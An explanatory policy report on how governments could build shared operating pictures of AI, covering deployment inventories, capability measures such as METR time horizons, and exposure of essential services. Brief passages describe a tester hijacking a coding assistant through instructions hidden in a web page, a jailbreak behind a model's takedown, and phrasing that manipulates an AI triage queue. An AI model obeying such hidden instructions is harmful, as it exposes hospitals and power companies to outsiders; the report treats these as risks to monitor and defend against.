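# Common operating pictures of AI for government coordination: deployment, capability change and threat exposure

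## What is a common operating picture, and what would one of AI show?

A common operating picture is a continuously updated account of a situation that several organisations share and act on. The term comes from the armed forces, and emergency managers later adopted it for fires, floods and accidents. A common operating picture of AI would record which systems are in use, who depends on them, how the systems' abilities are changing, and who could be harmed if the systems fail or someone misuses them.

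Agencies need a common operating picture when they have to act together on an AI model but each holds only some of the facts needed to judge its danger. For example, a cyber agency may know that the model can break into a certain kind of server, the health ministry may know that its hospitals run such servers, and a procurement office may know that the government bought access to the model last month.

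Something close to this happened in the United States in 2026. In March, according to AEI's *A new AI model just changed the cybersecurity game. Washington wasn't ready*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the AI company refused to let his department use its model Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. That spring Anthropic judged a new model, Mythos, too dangerous to release openly because it was skilled at cyberattacks, and gave controlled access to people who defend computer networks. Federal agencies then reportedly pressed for access to Mythos, even though the government had labelled Anthropic a risk. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. The government's reason was a "jailbreak" (a way round a model's safeguards). Anthropic disputed this and called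 the jailbreak narrow. Lawfare reported that the company also said many openly available models had the same weakness. Access returned on 30 June.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, blames the episode partly on the lack of "a shared factual basis", which left officials and executives inventing rules as they went. She criticizes the gap between the government and one company. Little is public about what each agency knew in June, so the case only partly illustrates the problem between agencies.

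### From headquarters maps to crisis meetings

The US Defense Department officially defined a common operating picture as "a single identical display of relevant information shared by more than one command," according to Nextgov's *Defense COPs out to UDOP* (2003). The familiar form is a map with symbols for friendly and enemy units, bridges and roads. If every headquarters sees the same map at the same time, commanders can plan together without first having to agree on where each unit is.

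Not everyone in defence liked the word "identical". An official interviewed by Nextgov wanted everybody to understand what was happening, which she thought was different from giving everybody the same view. She favoured a "user-defined" picture, from which people pull whatever they need. Another military definition, in Sõnaveeb's Estonian terminology entry *COP*, also describes a picture "tailored to the user's requirements" but based on common data. This looser version probably suits AI better. An intelligence agency and a hospital regulator are unlikely ever to look at the same screen, if only because of secrecy rules, but they can still draw on the same entries, so that when both mention a model they mean the same version with the same permissions.

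American emergency managers got their version of the common operating picture through the National Incident Management System, the country's standard method for running incidents of any size. FEMA's training course *IS-700.b An Introduction to the National Incident Management System* traces the method to a Californian firefighting scheme of the 1970s. The first edition came out in 2004, and revisions followed in 2008 and 2017. An August 2007 draft of the *National Incident Management System* (2007) treats the picture as ongoing work as well as a display. Staff gather, collate, synthesise, share and update information about traffic, weather, damage and available resources. People at the scene and people far from it should have the same information, so that they can make "effective, consistent, and timely decisions".

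The British counterpart is the Commonly Recognised Information Picture, or CRIP. The Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book* (2025), which sets out how central government responds to crises, defines the CRIP in its glossary as "a single, authoritative strategic overview of a crisis". Officials write it to a standard template for meetings in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR. Older guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists the contents as facts and figures, the main developments and decisions, trends, and upcoming decision points. The decision points tie the picture to decisions that someone must make by a set time, and a collection of facts about AI without them would be closer to a reference work.

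A CRIP supports COBR meetings, so it is used once a crisis is under way. A picture of AI would need to start earlier. The Cabinet Office distinguishes "rising tide" crises, which give days, weeks or months of notice, from "rapid onset" ones, which give little or none. Its example of a rising tide is an infectious disease spreading in another country, and one of its examples of rapid onset is a cyberattack on the health and care system. AI can cause both kinds, and a rising tide can turn into a rapid onset crisis. For example, models may get better at hacking for months without causing an emergency, and then be used in an attack on a hospital that takes an hour.

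### Perceiving, understanding, anticipating

A common operating picture is a means to situational awareness, which a team can lack even with excellent screens. The standard account of situational awareness comes from Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people make decisions in fast-moving settings such as cockpits. *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next.

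At the first level, perception, an official might learn that a developer now lets its coding assistant run commands on customers' servers. At the second level, she connects this with two other reports, that regional electricity companies are among the customers and that a tester has hijacked the assistant by hiding instructions in a web page. She now understands that an outsider might reach machines inside a power company. At the third level, she expects attempts before the flaw is fixed, because the developer needs three weeks to fix it and the trick is already circulating online, so she warns the power companies today.

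The Cabinet Office defines situational awareness in nearly the same steps, as knowledge of past and current events, their implications, and potential future developments. American writing on AI uses the term with a slightly different emphasis. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes it as the ability to monitor emerging AI capabilities and risks and understand what they imply for national security and society. This definition covers monitoring and understanding, but only the word "emerging" suggests projection, the level at which an official can still prevent something.

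### Products that resemble it

Governments already have several things that look like a common operating picture. One is the dashboard, which displays measures that someone chose in advance, such as user numbers or test scores. It can serve as the front page of a common operating picture. But when two sources disagree, a dashboard shows both figures, and a person still has to find out which is right. This process of combining reports into one assessed account is called fusion, and it makes up most of the work.

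An incident database records events that have already happened, so it omits dangerous models that have not yet harmed anyone. Its coverage also depends on who reports. Xavier (2026) points out in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that counts of AI incidents in the media can give early notice of a problem but are an incomplete measure of harm, because press attention varies a good deal between topics and over time.

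A threat assessment is a judgement about dangers at the time it was written. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it read, as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Agreement among five governments has some value, but a hospital's security chief would also want to know which models, which software and by when. They would want those answers updated as the facts change, which a one-off warning cannot do.

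An early-warning system is the tool most similar to a common operating picture. The Cabinet Office defines it as a system that combines monitoring, forecasting, communication and preparedness so that people can act before an event. An early-warning system for AI would use the same indicators as a common operating picture of AI. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that serves as evidence about something officials cannot see directly. The system would also need triggers, which are the indicator values at which a stated review or action is due. A common operating picture remains in use after a warning, when officials still have to see who is affected, what other agencies have done and which decision comes next.

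### The three parts of an AI picture

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it unobserved. Internal deployment means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or instead of public release.

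The first part of the picture, deployment status, covers which AI systems are available or running, in which version, for whom, and with what permissions and safeguards. The second, capability change, covers any change in what AI systems can do. A new model can bring such a change, but so can giving an existing model new tools or more computing time. Xavier, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes that substantial recent gains came from refinement after the main training run and from extra computation while a model is answering. Officials who counted only new models, or only the size of training runs, would miss some of these gains.

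Threat exposure, the remaining part, is how much harm AI misuse or failure could do to a particular asset or population despite existing defences. This is slightly broader than official British usage, in which a "threat" is malicious and an accident is a "hazard". An AI picture has to cover both, because when a hospital's AI system starts giving wrong answers, staff may not know for days whether somebody tampered with it.

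A hypothetical new model, Heron 4, shows why officials need all of this information together. It finds and exploits software flaws without help, better than anything before it, and a report on its capabilities would alarm any minister. But only 200 of the developer's own employees can use it, on machines with no internet connection, so for now a hospital is in hardly more danger than it was before Heron 4. How long that lasts depends on who gets access next, whether a thief could copy the model and when the developer plans to release it, and a capability report doesn't cover these things.

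Heron 2 is three years old and near the bottom of every ranking, so an analyst who follows capabilities would not mention it. A network of forty hospitals uses it to read referral letters and order patients by urgency. The supplier built it into the booking system long ago, and most of the hospitals no longer keep a manual list. If it fails, or if people learn that certain phrases in a letter move a patient up the queue, thousands of people could wait too long for treatment. Xavier warns public bodies not to mistake excellent test scores for reliability in an institution. Poor scores can mislead too, because they don't measure how many people depend on a system.

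A list of deployments would at least show the forty hospitals, but not that a nurse independently reads every referral in twelve of them and nobody does in the other twenty-eight. That difference in exposure determines which hospitals an official should call first. Exposure estimates also go out of date. Suppose the developer releases Heron 4 in the spring, and the supplier substitutes it for Heron 2 under the same product name. The hospitals' paperwork would stay the same, but their booking system would now run on a model that can attack the network it sits on, so an exposure estimate from January would no longer apply.

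### Why AI is harder to draw than a flood

A general knows where his own battalions are because they report to him, but most of the facts about a frontier model are held by the company that built it. CNAS found technical expertise in advanced AI "concentrated in a handful of companies", with the government trying to catch up. Developers had promised to share information voluntarily, but this had already run into difficulties, and CNAS expected the arrangement to weaken as developers had more to lose from openness.

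Unlike tanks or rivers, models can also be copied. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Anyone who downloads a copy can remove its safeguards or give it new tools, and has no duty to tell anyone. For these models, the picture could record that a copy is available and perhaps estimate how many people have one, but it could not list the copies.

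A common operating picture of AI can also go out of date quickly. A developer can change a model's permissions overnight without changing its name, so an entry that was right on Monday can be wrong on Tuesday with nothing visible to prompt a check. River levels change quickly too, but a gauge reading means the same thing this year as last.

Armies and fire services built their operating pictures on maps, and the most awkward difference may be that a picture of AI can't rely on one. The computers that run a model have a physical location, but the model may run in several countries at once, for users in others, and the damage may appear somewhere else again. A picture of AI would probably look more like a register of versions, linking each version to the organisations that depend on it and to whatever would break if it failed.

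### Whether such a picture exists

As far as the public record shows, no government had published a complete picture of this kind by December 2026, though some may hold more in secret and parts are under construction. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a classified assessment of how capable AI models are at cyberattack and cyberdefence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the order assigns a small group of national security officials to build the tests and decide which models cross a secret threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before selected partners receive them. This assessment supplies part of a picture, but it covers only capability in one field, and few people may read the results. According to Tucker's *The government's AI guardrails are taking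 shape behind closed doors* (2026), many details of the wider American process were still confidential in August.

Hersman observes that the channels for sharing information about cyber threats are fairly well developed, at least for unclassified material, but that government and industry have no established way to share information about biological threats. She proposes a fusion centre for AI threats. *After Mythos*, from another policy institute, IAPS, proposes giving a similar role to the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.

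## Which AI systems are in use, and who depends on them?

A fusion centre that tracks AI would need a list of the systems in use and the services that rely on them. As far as the public record shows, no government keeps a full list. Officials would have to work from inventories of government AI, a European database that has not opened, business surveys and developers' own usage reports.

Nine indicators describe deployment status. The table fills them in for Heron 2, the hypothetical old model that sorts referral letters for forty hospitals.

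| Indicator | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Heron 2, March update |
| Access tier | Business customers, through software suppliers |
| User numbers | 900 booking clerks |
| Tools and permissions | Reads letters and reorders the queue; cannot cancel appointments |
| Safeguards in force | Filter for instructions hidden in letters |
| Sectors served | Health |
| Dependence of essential services | 40 hospitals, most without a manual list |
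| Open-weight copies | None published |
| Internal deployment | None; the developer's staff use Heron 4 |

### What governments know about their own AI

Developers' own announcements are usually the best source for model, version and access tier. Anthropic, for example, announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected defenders access to Mythos. But an announcement is accurate only until the next change, and access to Mythos ended and resumed within June 2026. Announcements also don't identify everyone who uses a model.

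Government inventories start with the agencies that use AI. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) collects a yearly list of AI uses from federal agencies. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses in the latest edition, including 102 that run on Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Claude. When the Trump administration later ordered agencies to stop using Claude, those 25 entries served as a list of systems to replace. But the 102 Copilot entries don't identify the underlying model, because Copilot is a product name.

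The growth of government AI use is hard to measure from the inventory. GovExec reports growth of 105% over 2024, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports 69%. Both count roughly 3,600 uses in 2025, but they start from different 2024 totals. GovExec used 1,757, and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130, perhaps because agencies added entries late.

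Some of the growth comes only from fuller reporting. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, which accounts for over a quarter of the total increase on Brookings' figures. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much, and that it had started to report research projects. The list also includes pilots, plans and retired projects alongside working systems. Among the uses for which agencies reported a stage of development, Brookings found that nearly 60% were still in pilot or earlier.

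The inventory omits the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other national security uses. Civilian agencies also leave systems out. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency's inventory lacked a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot "high-impact", a label that requires an agency to manage certain risks. Managers disagreed with the label, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

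The risk label depends on whether AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this can be very hard to judge, and that officials could more easily say whether AI plays any part in the decision. Brookings found 32 uses that lost their risk label between 2024 and 2025, including machine learning that sorts threats reaching FBI field offices. For a common operating picture, it seems better to ask whether AI plays any part. Heron 2, for example, only puts letters in order and a doctor makes the medical decision, but patients still wait longer if the order is wrong.

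The inventory is also the best public source on safeguards in government systems, but its entries for over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required information on risk controls, according to Brookings. Even a complete entry would show only which safeguards an agency had switched on, and IAPS warns that existing tests cannot adequately measure how well safeguards work.

### A European register that has not opened

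The EU's AI Act provides for something closer to a register of deployed systems. Companies must enter "high-risk" systems, such as those used in schools, policing or the management of workers, in a central database. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the required fields, which include the system's trade name, its purpose, a short description of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and whether it is in service, withdrawn or recalled. Providers must keep the entries up to date, which would make the database more useful in an emergency than a yearly list.

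None of the fields records which general-purpose model a product runs on or how many users it has. If Heron 2 developed a fault, an official could search the database for products that sort referral letters, but not for products that run on Heron 2.

The database would also hold the least information on essential services. Under the European Commission's *Article 49*, AI for critical infrastructure goes into national registers instead. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on a trial site for the database, explains that this covers safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. Police, migration and border systems go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Organisations that use a high-risk system rather than sell it have to register only if they are public bodies or act for one, so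 a private hospital chain would usually not appear.

Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission would not establish the database before the second half of 2027. The duty to register formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Some companies may therefore have to register in a database that does not yet exist.

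### Counting users and sectors

Official business surveys are the best source on which sectors use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a survey the bureau runs every two weeks, reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* shows from the same survey that information, professional services, education and finance lead in AI use, while agriculture, transport and construction lag.

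Other ways of counting give much higher figures. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, 18% of firms used AI, but the share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms use AI more. For example, if one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, only 10% of firms use AI, but that firm employs 92% of the workers, not all of whom necessarily use AI themselves. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a separate survey of individuals in which about 41% reported using generative AI for work.

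Part of any jump in reported AI use among firms in November 2025 may come from a change in the Census Bureau's survey question. The Bureau had been asking whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but that month it began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A firm that used AI only for its accounts could now answer yes.

In Britain the share of businesses using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026, according to official figures in CMS's *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026). These figures cover only businesses with ten or more employees, so they aren't comparable with the American ones. They also exclude finance and insurance, according to a freedom-of-information reply from the national statistics office (ONS, 2026). This is a serious gap for a common operating picture, because banks run the payment system and finance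 is among the heaviest users of AI in the American data. A separate government survey, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewed the person responsible for technology at each of 3,500 businesses. DSIT acknowledges that this method gives no insight into "shadow" use, when staff use AI tools without approval.

Even a perfect adoption survey would leave most of the table blank. It would count a bakery that writes menus with a chatbot and a water company that controls its pumps with AI each as one business using AI, and it would not record which model either one uses.

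Developers know much more about user numbers because they hold the logs. Anthropic publishes some of this data in its Economic Index, which *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) classes as direct monitoring of usage. But each company decides what to publish and can describe only its own models. If a hospital reaches a model through booking software, the developer may see only the software company as its customer. Government figures on users are even rougher. An OMB official, quoted by FedScoop, said that more than three quarters of the large agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. That figure doesn't measure how many of those employees use it.

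### Looking for AI in what governments write

In a pilot study presented in July 2026, Atkinson and O'Bryan looked for AI-written text in documents that governments already publish. Outsiders can use this method to study bodies that don't publish an AI inventory, including armies.

The study covered 3,068 documents from ten sources, six Chinese and four American. The Chinese sources were the internet regulator, the science ministry, the army newspaper *PLA Daily* and three sets of AI-related documents from the central government's website. The American sources were the *Federal Register* (the official journal of the US government), the White House science office, news from the defence research agency DARPA, and the army journal *Military Review*. Documents from 2021, before chatbots were widely available, served as a baseline for those from 2024 to April 2026. A commercial detector called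 Pangram split each document into passages, classified each one, and reported the share of the document it judged AI-generated.

In 2021 the scores were close to zero everywhere. By 2026 four of the ten sources had statistically significant scores, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the average excluded zero:

| Source | Average share flagged in 2026 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| *PLA Daily* (China) | 14% | 9% to 21% |
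| Internet regulator (China) | 13% | 7% to 19% |
| Science ministry (China) | 11% | 2% to 21% |
| *Military Review* (US) | 10% | 4% to 17% |

An interval that excludes zero is fairly weak evidence of AI use, because a detector that wrongly flags a little human writing will produce one once the sample is large enough. The detector flagged about 1% of the internet regulator's text from 2021, which is probably close to its error rate on such documents, and the regulator's 13% is far above that. The science ministry's result is less certain, with only 42 documents for 2026 and an interval that starts at 2%. DARPA's average was 8%, but it came from 13 documents and its interval reached down to zero.

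Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that paraphrasing or an unfamiliar type of document can defeat detectors. Independent evidence on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited, so its scores do not establish that Chinese officials use AI more than American ones. Pangram also partly funded the study, although Atkinson and O'Bryan point to independent evaluations that rank its detector as the best commercial one.

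The larger problem for a common operating picture is that a positive result is hard to interpret. Serving officers and outside researchers write most of *Military Review*, so its score is some evidence of how they draft essays but very little evidence about the army's operations. The detector also can't identify which model wrote a passage. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest running the test monthly on a fixed set of sources and treating a change as a reason to look more closely, through interviews or procurement records. That seems about right for such a cheap and indirect indicator.

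### Hidden dependence

Officials who use a developer's contracts to find out which essential services depend on its model can miss services that reach the model through other software. Suppose a region has 20 essential services, among them hospitals, water companies and emergency call centres. Twelve buy access to the model directly from its developer. Four more have no contract with the developer, but their scheduling or billing software sends work to the same model. The last four don't use it.

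Sixteen of the 20 services depend on the model, but an inventory of contracts with the developer shows only 12. If the model goes offline, officials with the inventory will call those 12. Staff at the four dependent services missing from the inventory may spend the first few hours looking for a fault in their own systems.

A contract list can also understate dependence when a service tries to stop using a model. One of the twelve services could cancel its contract and still depend on the model through its payroll software.

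This kind of indirect use already happens. Brookings cites *Wall Street Journal* reports that the Defense Department used Anthropic's Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, through a contract with Palantir, a data-analysis company. A search for contracts with Anthropic would not have found the Palantir contract. Civilian agencies also rely heavily on outside suppliers. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of deployed federal uses whose origin is known.

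One way to find the missing four is for every service to ask its software suppliers which models they use, and for those suppliers to ask their own. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their procurement dependencies on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months. But if a supplier switches models the day after a quarterly review, the record could be wrong for three months.

### Identifiers for agents

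For AI agents, officials also need to know what each one is allowed to do. An agent that can read a hospital's calendar poses less risk than one that can change prescriptions, even if both run on the same model. No broad public source covers agents' tools and permissions. The organisation that runs an agent has the agent's settings and logs, while outsiders mostly have the supplier's product description.

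IAPS proposes that US federal agencies give each of their AI agents an identifier. OMB would write the guidance for civilian agencies, with help from the government's standards and cybersecurity agencies, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would do the same for their own networks. An agency could then attach permissions to each identifier, track what the agent does, and cut off its access if it fails or an attacker takes it over.

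An agency might register an AI agent as number 4471 and record its owner, its model version and its permission to read invoices but not pay them. The agency would log each of the agent's actions under that number. If a developer reported a flaw in the model version, the agency could search for all the agents that use it, including any that arrived inside a supplier's software, and suspend them within minutes.

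If the software suppliers in the 20-service example ran agents with such identifiers, the same search would find the four hidden services. This would work only if the suppliers took part and updated the record whenever they changed the model. The proposal covers federal agencies, so it would exclude most hospitals and water companies. Ordinary software that sends text to a model in the background might not count as an agent, and attackers have no reason to register their agents.

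### Models inside companies and models on the loose

Internal deployment is hard to see because the only users work for the developer. IAPS notes that companies' internal models are often more capable than their public ones. The best outside source of information is testing by bodies such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce. But testing of internal models is voluntary and uneven, and the existing agreements with CAISI appear to cover only models that companies plan to release. CAISI could therefore test a public model thoroughly while a stronger one was already writing code inside the company. Even a short entry in a common operating picture would help if it recorded how many staff use the internal model and whether the model can reach the internet.

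Someone has usage figures for an internal model, but once a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), nobody has complete figures on its use. Download counts from the sites that host the files are the best available measure, but they can be too high or too low. One engineer may download the same model ten times while testing, and another may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines. A cloud company that runs an open-weight model for customers can count those customers, but it has no data on copies elsewhere.

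Officials can't count how many people use private copies of AI models, how many of those copies have lost their safeguards, or how many agents run on them. If researchers find a dangerous flaw in a model, the developer can publish a corrected version, but neither the developer nor the government can tell how many people still run the old one.

The remaining evidence is indirect, such as procurement records. Atkinson and O'Bryan cite Cheung and Lau, who collected Chinese military tenders from the second half of 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models. A tender shows that a military unit wanted the model, but not how many copies it now runs.

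## How can officials tell that AI capabilities have changed?

Officials who know where a model runs still need to know what it can do, and nobody can determine this just by inspecting the model. They have to rely on indicators: tests by government institutes, public benchmarks, the length of the tasks that models complete, experiments with human workers, and estimates of how much AI research is now done by AI.

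### Government tests and public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If Heron 4 scores 62% on a benchmark and Heron 3 scored 48%, Heron 4 is better at those tasks. A minister would still not know whether the extra 14 points reflect any new ability that matters, such as breaking into a hospital's server.

Government institutes can choose tasks that bear directly on national security. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government and works with developers before release. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September that, according to AISI results published in May, the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend. In the United States, CAISI also evaluates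 models, and Executive Order 14409 set up classified cyber tests.

AISI reported its result as a task length because that is easier to interpret than a score. The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

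METR first collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. The set it used in early 2026 had 228 tasks, which would take a person from one second to more than 20 hours. METR then pays professionals, averaging about five years' experience, to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one very slow person has less effect on the result (the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours). If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates how long it would take.

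Next, the model attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length along the bottom. On a logarithmic scale the step from one hour to two is as wide as the step from ten hours to twenty. The formula that METR (2026) published in March can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* is the steepness of the curve. METR picks the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The horizon *h* is the task length at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

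Suppose Heron 4 has a 50% horizon of eight hours and a steepness of 1. It would then complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. With the same horizon but a steepness of 0.5, it would reach 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. An official who wants to know whether a criminal could depend on Heron 4 therefore needs the 80% horizon as well as the 50% one.

People often misread time-horizon figures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult tasks are, and that an AI agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. An average success rate of 50% can also include very different results on individual tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always completed a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The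 people METR timed were new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new employee's work than of an experienced one's.

### Current readings and how fast they go stale

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

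At this pace, a common operating picture needs a date beside every capability figure. If the best model's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it is now about 1.8 times as long as a three-month-old reading shows (2^(3/3.6)), and about 10 times as long as a year-old reading shows (2^(12/3.6)).

| Age of the reading | Growth if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 5 months |
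|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 5.3 times |

If the trend holds, the best public model will manage tasks of about 48 hours in February 2027 and 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, in November 2027. The second figure is much less certain. Task length rose from one hour to 27 in the 20 months to November 2026, doubling every 4.2 months, which is somewhat slower than METR's fitted trend. At that rate, a year-old figure would be too low by a factor of seven.

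The calculation applies to the best model available at a given time. Heron 2's reading doesn't go out of date in this way, although it can change if somebody gives the model new tools. The best available capability also improves in jumps, so a reading can stay correct for two months and then become badly wrong on the day a new model is released.

### The pace is more certain than the level

*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's time-horizon idea to a different benchmark, finds a doubling time of 4.8 months, roughly in line with METR and AISI. But it gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 12. Officials should therefore record which test produced each number, because an entry with only "Opus 4.6: 12 hours" would mislead readers.

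Human timings are one source of error in METR's time horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with this kind of uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when METR enlarged its task set in January.

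Time horizons may also greatly overstate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with OpenAI's and Google's data on internal tasks. At 80% success, the horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR horizons from a different capability score, which adds error. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, and if more than a fifth were, no model could reach 80% success at any task length. Still, a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference between tidy test tasks and messy work.

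METR has added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Officials can therefore be fairly confident that models can handle long programming tasks, but much less confident that they can run an investigation or plan a campaign.

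### Experiments with people

Another way to measure a change in capability is to see how much faster people work with a new model. Experiments that compare people who have AI with people who don't are getting harder to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes two such experiments at METR. The first, with data from early 2025, found that AI tools slowed experienced software developers by about 20%. In the second, which began in August 2025, more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The people most likely to refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the experiment would understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

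METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, so the speed-up may not apply to other work. But governments could copy the design, for example to test whether a new model helps beginners break into a practice network faster than the previous one.

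### RAND's indicators and AI's share of AI research

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, recommend following several imperfect indicators at once. They suggest time horizons, results on privately held benchmarks, and AI researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They think trends in computing power and investment also have some predictive value. They warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

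The report gives two examples of triggers for rethinking plans that assume slow progress. One is AI that can complete several-week software projects without help. Counting two 40-hour weeks as "several", the best public models would reach this length on METR's scale, at 50% success, around May 2027 if the trend holds. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research "the leading indicator most relevant to rapid capability gains", because better models could help build their successors.

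Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers. These figures can't be compared with each other or with RAND's 50%, because Anthropic's is a share of projects led, OpenAI's is a share of working days and RAND's is a share of research automated. Working days are also a poor measure of progress if the agents spend them on unimportant tasks.

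OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. In November the company's figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), showed agents completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. The agents did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Agents can evidently complete some tasks that take days and still fail many that take hours, so a company's best example is a poor guide to how its agents perform on average.

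### What spoils the readings

A test is saturated when models pass nearly all of it, leaving too few failures to show where a model's limit lies. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, pointed out that Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

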